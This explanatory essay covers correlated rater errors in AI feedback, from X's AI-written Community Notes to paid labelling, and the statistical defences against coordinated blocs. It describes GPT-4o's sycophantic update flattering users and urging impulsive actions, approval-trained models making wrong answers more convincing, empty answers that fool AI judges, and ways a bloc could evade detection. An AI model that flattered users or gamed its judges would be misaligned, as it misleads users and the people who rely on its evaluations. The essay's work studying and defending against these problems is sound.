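The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that no note was displayed for 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November midterm elections. The figure does not show why the notes were missing.

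Better writing may overcome some of the disagreement between raters. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 15.8% of political notes written by AI, compared with 5.7% of those written by people. Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it argumentative or speculative if AI wrote it. AI and human writers choose different posts, so these differences may not be due to wording alone.

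### Notes written by AI

X announced in July 2025 that it would let outside developers submit notes written by AI, which would be labeled. X said humans would still be in charge because human raters would decide which notes appeared, Indicator reported. The first AI writer began writing notes in September 2025. Within a year, AI was writing most of the notes that X displayed, and X ran the main AI writer itself.

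Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's Community Writer system produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, counted six accounts running the system in September, which together wrote more than 90% of all AI notes.

| Period | Source | Writers counted | Share of displayed notes |
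|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after launch | Columbia Journalism Review | 8 AI accounts | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | R Street Institute | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Indicator | 8 AI accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | Miller and colleagues | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | DiResta | X's 6 accounts | 55% |

Formally, the Community Writer follows the same rules as AI writers built by outside developers. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number that raters reject, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. But DiResta points out that X can use its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders must pay for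 both.

Human ratings guide the Community Writer at almost every step. One model chooses which posts to attempt, based on training data about which past posts received displayed notes. Two versions of the language model Grok, one with extra training on what people previously found helpful, then write up to three drafts each. Another model, also trained on ratings, picks the best draft from each version. Further models discard drafts that seem likely to fail, one of them by comparing each draft with the system's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. After submission, a final model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes it predicts will fail.

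According to DiResta, the system wrote about 240,000 drafts in June, of which only about 3,600 were displayed. This selection favours whatever raters approve of, much as RLHF does, and experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The Community Writer has some protection that the models in those experiments lacked. It searches for evidence, and one of its checks compares images in a post with screenshots of the cited sources. Its notes also need approval from people who usually disagree.

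The published measures of success track raters' approval, not accuracy. The R Street Institute found that 88.8% of AI notes that reached a verdict were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones, and treats this as a sign of quality. Deleting notes before raters can formally reject them may inflate such a figure. With deleted notes included, DiResta puts the success rate of X's AI writers at about 9%, similar to that of other leading AI writers and below that of some of the most prolific humans.

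### One writer and many raters

A persuasive mistake in a note has always been able to mislead its raters together, because they all read the same text. Now that one system writes about half of the displayed notes, the same mistake can also appear in many of them. Suppose a false claim appears in 20 posts, and any writer has a 10% chance of misreading the evidence. If 20 people write the notes independently, two notes will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 are wrong is negligible. If one model writes them all and reads the evidence the same way each time, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are wrong. A rater who saw several of these wrong notes might take their agreement as confirmation.

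Human writers also share sources and prejudices, so they are less independent than this example assumes. But an AI note often leaves raters without a human note to compare it with. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. These people may also have been less likely to notice what the note left out, as were annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions before choosing their own labels. Raters who checked a note by asking Grok would be consulting a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

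One group's votes could also affect notes that the group never rated. If raters regularly reject notes about elections, an AI writer that learns from their ratings may avoid the topic. The model that chooses posts already skips some good candidates. X's largest feed of posts for AI writers covered 73.4% of the posts that later received a displayed note from a human, but only 55.8% remained after the model's selection.

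A bloc might also exploit automatic deletion. The system can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, whereas X's formula effectively requires at least five ratings before it marks a note as unhelpful. A few hostile accounts might therefore get a note removed more easily by rating it quickly. The deletion model makes this harder by accounting for which side each rating comes from, and Miller and colleagues report no such attack.

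The AI writer is a common cause in the sense that it now shapes what a large pool of raters sees. It may also have made their errors more correlated, but that is an inference. The R Street Institute warned that a few operators could introduce a consistent bias, though it expected the agreement rule to offer partial protection. Testing for that bias would require checking a sample of displayed AI notes against outside evidence to see whether their mistakes lean in the same direction more often than mistakes in human notes do.

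### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users mostly rate answers that nobody else sees, but their feedback can still contain a shared error. After a sycophantic update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

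The change in behaviour is well established, and OpenAI confirms that it added the signal. OpenAI inferred that the clicks played a part, but its account does not compare the update with the same update trained without them, so it does not show how much they contributed.

If OpenAI is right, the sycophancy in GPT‑4o came from correlated errors that nobody coordinated. People who like being agreed with err in the same direction, even when each of them clicks honestly. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 50% of plain answers and 53% of flattering ones. With 1,000 clicks on each kind, the three-point difference could easily be chance. With a million on each, the margin of error is about 0.14 points, and training will treat flattery as a reliable sign of quality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so even a slight shared preference would stand out.

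The trial before launch could not correct this error because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Users who enjoyed the flattery would make the update look successful in the clicks and choices, and perhaps in the usage data. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The expert testers who had doubts were instead judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

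OpenAI later said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials went well. In effect, user approval becomes evidence of what users like, and someone else must weigh it against what the company wants the model to do.

### Paid raters and shared tools

Paid raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better could end up sharing its errors. The experiments on suggested labels showed that annotators readily adopt a model's view when researchers present it to them. Those experiments did not measure how many paid raters consult a model unasked. A labelling firm would struggle to find out from the labels, because raters who do this may score better on the firm's usual quality checks.

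Suppose honest raters judge independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right on every comparison. Now suppose 40% of them start submitting the choices of one chatbot, which is right 85% of the time.

| What the firm could measure | No AI use | 40% copy one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater's score on test questions | 80% | 82% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | Nearly 100% | 85% |

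A firm normally sees only the first two rows, and both improve. The last row gets worse because the copied votes exceed the critical share, above which the majority is wrong whenever the chatbot is wrong. That share is 37.5% when honest raters are right 80% of the time. The loss is smaller in small panels, because honest majorities there make more mistakes and the chatbot corrects some of them.

Fraudulent accounts do similar damage. If one person operates five accounts, their preferences count five times in the reward model, even if no two of the accounts ever judge the same comparison. When people share an account, the person who labels the data may not be the one who passed the screening test. If each comparison has only one label, as most did for InstructGPT, a firm cannot detect either practice by looking for suspicious agreement on individual items, and would have to check other records,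 such as logins, payment details or the time spent on each task.

Outsiders usually have neither the labels nor those records. Much of the field evidence on manipulation comes from Community Notes, partly because X publishes its ratings, so the number of cases found there is weak evidence about whether manipulation is more common there than in paid labelling.

### Manipulation that leaves no trace

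Indicator's five accounts left evidence by repeating one another's text. A more careful group could vote honestly on unrelated posts, stop after one campaign and use a language model to reword every note. Its votes would then look much like those of ordinary partisans.

Even complete public data may not reveal that several accounts have one operator. For months, analysts counted the notes written by X's AI accounts without knowing who ran them. The R Street Institute described the operators as unknown, and in May 2026 Indicator attributed the growing power of AI writers to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. The shared operator became clear when X published its paper and code. These accounts wrote notes rather than voting on them, and they were labeled as AI. A bloc of voters would carry no label and would have more reason to conceal itself.

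A more sensitive search for coordination also flags more innocent people. The 1.3 million people who have rated notes form about 845 billion possible pairs. If one honest pair in a billion happened to vote alike closely enough to look coordinated, a search of all pairs would produce about 845 false alarms. Investigators can avoid most of these by requiring more evidence, such as identical text, but they will then miss groups that take care not to leave it.

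The number of known cases cannot show how common manipulation is, because the share of campaigns that investigators detect is unknown. One known case suggests about two campaigns if investigators detect half of them, but about fifty if they detect one in fifty. The same uncertainty applies to Arena, whose operators knew of no attempt in January 2025.

Manipulated feedback is even harder to recognise after training. The developer may have records of who clicked on what, but everyone else sees only the finished model. A slant in its answers could come from a bloc, from users' sincere preferences or from other parts of the training. The GPT-4o problem was noticed within days because the change was abrupt and hundreds of millions of people were using the product. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of several updates, users would have had no sharp contrast to notice, and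 their clicks might have continued to show no problem.

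## Tests of defences

A careful bloc may leave no trace in its votes, so developers need defences that work without identifying its members. They can change how they collect, pool and train on judgments, and compare the results with evidence from outside the pool.

### Hiding labels and suggestions

Asking raters for a private answer before showing them any labels guards against herding and the influence of suggested labels that Schroeder and colleagues measured, because raters cannot copy a label they have not seen. It does not protect against earlier influences, such as a news story or a slant in the raters' instructions.

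*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation project at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and marked what each revealed about its speaker, for example that the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. They labelled the sentences independently, before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then audited a random sample of the labels and reviewed selected cases where a model disagreed with the annotator.

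Reviewing disagreements saves expert time, but it cannot find mistakes that the annotator and the model share, which only the random audits could find. GPT-4o also influenced the annotators by helping the team develop more detailed guidelines. Language experts checked its suggestions, but any slant they missed would have reached every annotator. Gao and colleagues did not compare their labels with labels from people who saw model suggestions first, so their work shows that the procedure is practical but does not show how much it helps.

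Hiding suggestions also withholds good advice, which makes people more accurate, as it did for the medical trainees who saw a diagnostic system's predictions. A developer can keep the benefits of both hiding and showing suggestions by recording a private label, then showing the suggestion and recording a second label, though this takes more of each rater's time.

### Assigning raters at random

Assigning raters to comparisons at random limits a bloc's influence. Suppose a developer has 5,000 raters, 50 of whom belong to a bloc, and assigns five at random to each comparison. The bloc can outvote the other raters on its own only if it holds at least three of the five places, which happens in about one in 100,000 comparisons (roughly 10 × 0.01³). It can also swing the vote when honest raters disagree, but this effect is small too. If honest raters are right 70% of the time, the bloc lowers the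 accuracy of the majority vote from 83.7% to 82.8%.

If raters choose what they rate, all 50 members of a bloc can judge the same comparison. If 20 honest raters also judge it, the bloc casts 71% of the votes. On Community Notes, X limits this kind of concentration with a check based on requested ratings.

Random assignment does not help when a false belief has spread through the whole population of raters. If a false report has convinced 60% of the 5,000 raters, the majority of a random panel of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Random assignment also fits badly with feedback from chatbot users, because a stranger assigned to judge an answer would not know what the user wanted, and the user may not want a stranger to read it.

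### Recruiting raters with different exposures

A developer who cannot undo a persuasive message can look for raters it has not reached. Suppose a misleading article has convinced 60% of raters in one country but only 10% in each of two others, and that raters it did not convince answer correctly 80% of the time. Only 32% of raters in the first country answer correctly, but 59% do in a pool drawn equally from all three countries, so the majority of a large pool is correct again.

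The raters from elsewhere must also know the subject. If raters in the other two countries whom the article did not reach are right only 65% of the time, correct answers fall to 49.7% of the mixed pool, and the majority is wrong. A developer may therefore have to choose between raters who know a subject and raters who have not heard the same false story about it.

Using a variety of models in panels of AI judges has helped less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or architecture, which is a reason to mix developers and architectures. But accurate models also shared more errors, so choosing the best judges makes it harder to choose independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found especially strong dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from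 different providers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Planting items with known answers

Labelling firms mix in comparisons whose answers they already know and drop raters who get too many wrong. This removes careless and incompetent raters, but it spends part of the labelling budget on answers the firm already has. It is much weaker against correlated error, because a bloc member can answer every ordinary item honestly and lie only about one company, and a persuaded rater may be wrong only about the subject of the persuasion. To catch either, the firm would have to know the subject in advance and plant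 items on it.

Cai and Li propose a different check for chatbot users, who write their own questions. Two models, one known to be better overall, answer each question. If attentive users prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, someone who picks it in 52 of 100 comparisons is probably choosing almost at random, and the company can discard that person's votes. The company doesn't need to know which answer was better in any particular case.

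Cai and Li's method for filtering out inattentive users needs an outside estimate of how much better one model is than the other. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference in quality, or mostly careless about a large one. Cai and Li suggest getting the estimate by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples. Their analysis covers users who vary in attention, but not users who coordinate. Someone who votes carefully except when an answer mentions a certain company would look attentive and stay in the pool.

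### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Developers can also give more influence to better raters. The standard method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates accuracy without an answer key. In simplified form, it takes the majority's answers as a first guess and measures how often each rater matches them. It then recomputes the answers, giving each rater a weight that depends on their estimated accuracy p:

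weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The new answers give new estimates of each rater's accuracy, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing. A rater with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the combined weight of five raters with p = 0.6. This weighting is the best way to combine votes if the accuracy estimates are right and the raters err independently.

A consistent bloc can exploit the method because its members agree with one another. Suppose ten raters judge a long series of comparisons. Six are honest, err independently and are right 70% of the time. The other four always vote for the answer that favours a certain company, which is the better answer half the time. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right 63% of the time. The bloc needs only two honest votes for a majority, so each member matches the majority 86% of the time, while each honest rater matches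 it only 61% of the time. The resulting weights add up to 7.3 for the bloc and 2.7 for the honest raters. From then on the bloc decides every comparison, and accuracy drops to 50%. A majority vote among the honest raters alone would have been right 84% of the time.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested another way to estimate raters' accuracy and gave more weight to those whose votes tend to vary together with other people's. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time, and used the pooled labels to train simulated robots to walk and run. In most cases the weighted labels produced better results than majority votes, especially when the raters differed greatly in accuracy.

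Earlier work had shown that this method withstands small groups that try to mislead the pool, and that its weights can reveal them. But the method assumes that raters' errors are independent, and a minority can defeat it. In the example of ten raters, it would also give the bloc all the weight, because the votes of four people who always vote together are far more correlated than those of six people who are each right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, it would take 20 honest raters to outweigh the four.

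Both methods need several labels per comparison and a record of who gave each one. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically don't include both, partly because collecting them is expensive.

### Modelling what raters share

A better pooling rule would recognise that the four bloc members agree for some reason other than accuracy. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, can represent this. Write each vote vᵢ and the correct answer y as +1 or −1. The probability of a set of votes is then proportional to:

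exp(Σ aᵢ y vᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ)

Here aᵢ measures how strongly the correct answer influences rater i, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly raters i and j tend to agree whatever the correct answer is. Large values of J between the four bloc members can explain their agreement without treating them as accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI judges, which may share prompts or ways of failing.

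The number of pairs limits the approach. Ten judges form 45 pairs, but 5,000 raters form about 12.5 million, and most of those pairs will never have judged the same item. The approach is therefore better suited to small panels whose members label every item than to large crowds.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead look for hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One factor is supposed to be quality, and the others are influences such as length or style. They tested two versions on 12 public datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, the first version's error was about 13% lower than a majority vote's on average and 26.8% lower at best. On the other six, which asked for a choice between two labels or answers, accuracy was as follows:

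| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

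Dawid–Skene did better than a majority vote on three datasets and worse on the other three, trailing by about 15 percentage points on each of the two PKU datasets. The second version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six datasets, but the first version did worse than the majority vote on three.

Zhao and colleagues also tested empty answers that fool AI judges. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while CARE never did. CARE accepted some other empty answers up to half the time.

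By default, CARE treats the factor that explains the most shared variation between judges as quality. This assumption is reasonable when most judges respond mainly to quality. But if a persuasive tone sways them more than quality does, CARE will treat the tone as quality and give higher scores to answers that have it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is in doubt. This works only if the people who rate the examples are not swayed by the same tone.

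### Deciding when to stop asking

JABER, the quality-control procedure by Yang and colleagues, addresses the false confidence that builds up when a developer keeps asking for more opinions. In its model, the probability that a reviewer supports a label depends on two quantities. One, w, is how strongly the label's correctness influences reviewers. The other, d, is how strongly a shared bias pushes them towards supporting it:

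P(support a correct label) = σ(w + d)

P(support a wrong label) = σ(−w + d)

σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. If d is greater than w, reviewers support even a wrong label more than half the time. A procedure that ignores the bias adds w to its log-odds for every supporting review and subtracts w for every opposing one, so its confidence in the wrong label keeps rising towards certainty.

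For example, if w is 1 and d is 2, reviewers support a wrong label 73% of the time. Starting from even odds, the procedure will typically reach odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong label after 20 reviews.

With these values, unbiased reviewers would support a correct label 73% of the time, exactly as often as biased reviewers would support a wrong one, so no number of reviews can distinguish the two cases. A procedure that allows for bias at least avoids becoming certain. If it starts with a 70% probability that the label is correct and a 30% probability of bias, the probability that the label is correct levels off at about 84%, however many more reviewers agree.

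JABER tracks the probability of each combination of correctness and bias. It then accepts the label, requests another review, gets a new label, sends the case to an arbitrator or leaves it unresolved. It plans several steps ahead to minimise the combined cost of labour and mistakes.

JABER tracks bias and correctness together. In 25 simulated settings, this reduced loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked them separately. The loss combined mistakes and reviews, with each mistake counting 80 times as much as a review. In six other simulated settings with the same weighting, JABER's loss was 2.5% to 11% lower than that of a procedure that ignored shared bias. These simulations gave JABER the correct strength of each bias, which a developer facing an unfamiliar campaign would not know.

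Yang and colleagues also tested JABER on 40 factual claims, using AI judges that had all read the same background text, which was sometimes misleading. One text gave the publication date of *The Hobbit* as 22 September 1937, a day late. This led the judges to replace a correct label with a wrong one, and JABER put the probability that the new label was correct at 76%. JABER still sent the case to an arbitrator that had not read the text. The arbitrator searched for evidence itself and restored the correct label.

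JABER and four of the alternatives made no errors on the 40 claims. JABER cost 2.7% less than the version that tracked bias separately, but 19% more when the penalties for mistakes and unresolved cases were lower. The arbitrator's separate evidence probably mattered more than these small differences in planning.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share the same errors or only a smaller group does. It recommends using examples with trusted answers to choose the method before applying it to new data.

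### Rewarding honest answers

Developers can also pay raters in a way that makes honesty profitable, even when nobody can check the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several such schemes for preference data. In peer prediction, a rater's payment depends on how well their answer predicts another rater's:

payment = ln[P(other's answer given yours) / P(other's answer)]

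Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters then agree 68% of the time. A rater earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 for a match and loses 0.45 for a mismatch. If the others are honest, a rater who thinks A is better can expect to gain 0.07 by saying so and lose 0.21 by lying.

If all raters instead agree to always say A, each earns 0.31 every time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) calls truth-telling "one equilibrium among many" and notes that uninformative answers can earn at least as much.

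Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version that removes this incentive by having a separate model, called the expert, supply the probabilities. Once the expert predicts that everyone will say A, another participant who says A improves no prediction and earns no reward. The researchers prove that honesty is then an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their basic proof assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related, though a large and varied pool can approximately replace that assumption.

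The proof also assumes that each participant bases a report only on their own answer to the question. A bloc can break this assumption if its members always choose the answer that favours one company. If the expert learns this pattern, each member's report predicts the others' perfectly. With two equally common answers, that earns ln 2, or 0.69, about ten times the honest payment.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on AI models, not on paid raters. Training with peer-prediction rewards restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in malicious training, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The result is encouraging for supervising strong models with weak ones. It is weaker evidence about how the method would work on people who want to change a chatbot's behaviour, because they may gladly give up a small payment to do so.

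Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, raters give their own answer and predict how other people will answer, and the answer that is more common than predicted wins. Suppose 65% of raters believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the rest know that it is Harrisburg. Those who know the right answer may also know that the mistake is common. If raters predict on average that 75% will say Philadelphia, Harrisburg wins because it gets 35% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%. The rule can therefore correct a mistake shared by the majority, which few other pooling rules can do, but only if an informed minority remains and knows what the others believe.

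A bloc can also manipulate this method more easily than a majority vote. Suppose again that honest raters are right 80% of the time and know this about one another. Those who favour the better answer, A, expect 68% of people to choose it, and those who favour B expect 32% to choose A. The average prediction for A is 61%, and A wins because its actual share, 80%, is higher. A bloc can vote for B while predicting that everybody will choose A, which makes A less popular than predicted. The bloc needs only about 16% of the pool to reverse the result, compared with 37.5% under a majority vote.

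### Training that tolerates bad labels

If bad labels reach the dataset, a developer can still choose a training method that limits their effect. One version of DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, assumes that every label had the same known probability ε of being flipped. Its loss function for a pair with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂ is:

[(1 − ε) × loss(y₁ preferred) − ε × loss(y₂ preferred)] / (1 − 2ε)

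If 70% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A's share of the labels falls to 62%. The corrected loss recovers the true share, (0.62 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 70%. When half the labels are flipped (ε = 0.5), they contain no information about the raters' preferences, and the formula divides by zero.

This correction cannot restore the right answer's lead once a bloc has overturned it, because it moves every share further from one half but never across it. If a bloc with 30% of the votes pushes A's share from 70% down to 49%, setting ε to 0.3 lowers it further to 47.5% and widens the wrong answer's lead. This may be why a noise-tolerant version of DPO barely helped in Fu and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

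Other methods allow for a manipulator who chooses which labels to corrupt. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers and estimate them along with the reward. They prove that their method recovers the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the number could grow from 100 in a dataset of 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a dataset of a million. A bloc that always makes up 1% of raters would contribute 10,000 bad labels to the larger dataset, so the guarantee does not cover it.

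*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows a fixed share ε of the data to be corrupted, but its guarantee is weaker. If the data cover every kind of behaviour well, the limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, the limit grows with the fourth root of ε, so reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% lowers it only to about a third of its original value.

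Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend a simplified form of DPO against the kind of targeted flips they had studied earlier. The developer supplies an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels. Their method, Trim-K, then deletes the K pairs whose flipping could shift the training gradient most, whether or not anyone flipped them. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest shift that flipping any remaining pair could cause, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most:

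Kδ / (N − K)

This holds for every possible choice of flips, but deleting honest pairs also changes what the model learns. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs could each cause a shift of 2, and the rest a shift of up to 1. Without any defence, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02. Trimming lowers the limit on the shift from flips to about 0.01, but the general formula allows up to 0.03 more for the deleted data, which brings the total to 0.04. The actual damage may be much smaller if the deleted pairs resembled the others, but the general guarantee with trimming is weaker than the simple limit without a defence.

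The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments, where it helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs. A softer version gives such pairs less weight instead of deleting them, which keeps more of the honest data. Both versions need a realistic value of K, and a developer who has not detected a bloc has little basis for choosing that value. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes more generally that methods designed for a particular kind of noise may be designed for the wrong kind, while methods designed for the worst case tend to be overly cautious.

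### Removing the incentive to exaggerate

Raters may misreport their preferences to get more of what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. One cares only about one quality, say accuracy, and the other only about another, say politeness. Policy A provides 0.5 of each, and policy B provides 0.75 of accuracy and no politeness. Honest reports lead to A, which has a total benefit of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 and B is chosen instead. The dishonest rater gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

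A strategyproof method is one in which no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if such a method has to work for all possible preferences, in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k raters, or 2.5% with 40 raters. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, which implies that the method must either follow a single fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

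They do better by assuming that training can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median value for every feature, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. If five raters value a feature at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last can claim a value of 100 without moving the median from 0.5. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more labels, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and labels grow.

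A median loses information about how strongly people feel, and the method needs many labels from each person, which rules out users who only occasionally give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The guarantee also covers only one dishonest rater at a time. If 20% of raters agree to report extremely high values, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest raters' values. This does limited harm when honest raters nearly agree and more when they are divided. Strategyproof training does not affect errors caused by persuasion, because a persuaded rater has no reason to lie.

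### What agreement cannot show

None of the methods that work from votes alone can distinguish between the following two pools of raters. In the first, raters are right 80% of the time on every comparison. In the second, they are right 80% of the time on nine comparisons out of ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, where something has misled most of them. If raters in both pools judge independently within each comparison, and the better answer is equally likely to appear first or second, the two pools produce the same distribution of votes.

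Two raters agree 68% of the time in both pools, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whichever answer is more popular. Every other pattern of votes is also equally likely in both pools. For example, an 8–2 split for the right answer in the first pool is as likely as an 8–2 split for the wrong answer on the second pool's misleading comparisons. An analyst who sees only the votes therefore cannot tell the pools apart, even with unlimited data, although a large majority is always right in the first pool and wrong a tenth of the time in the second.

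Agreement between real judgments can be almost useless for identifying which choices are correct. When Yang and colleagues tested AI judges on deliberately tricky comparisons from a dataset called LLMBar, follow-up judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5% of the time.

Methods such as CARE and Dawid–Skene get around this limit by making assumptions about the raters, such as that quality influences them more than anything else does. The votes cannot confirm such an assumption, but a modest number of trustworthy answers can. On 100 randomly chosen comparisons with known answers, the first pool's majority would make no mistakes and the second's would make about ten.

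### Checking against outside evidence

An expert audit can supply those answers, and it can catch errors caused by persuasion, coordination or a model's wording. But a random audit can miss errors concentrated on one topic. Suppose 20% of individual labels are normally wrong, and a bloc has raised this to 60% on a topic that accounts for 1% of the data. A random audit of 1,000 labels would find about 204 errors instead of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce. An audit of 100 labels on the affected topic would find about 60 instead of 20. Auditing each sensitive topic separately can therefore reveal more, though developers may not think of the topic a bloc has chosen.

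Auditors also need evidence independent of the raters'. An expert who sees the existing label, reads the same article as the raters or asks the same chatbot may repeat the raters' mistake. At Duolingo, the senior expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule protects reasonable judgments on ambiguous sentences but also preserves some shared errors.

Expert time is expensive, and an audit helps only if the company acts on the findings. For example, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

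Developers can check answers to some tasks without raters, by running a program, verifying a proof by computer or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Neither a bloc nor a persuasive answer can change these results by influencing people. The check still has to cover what the developer cares about, and the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did not.

Much of what chatbots do cannot be checked this way. For example, no test can establish whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation is kind enough, so developers have to ask people.
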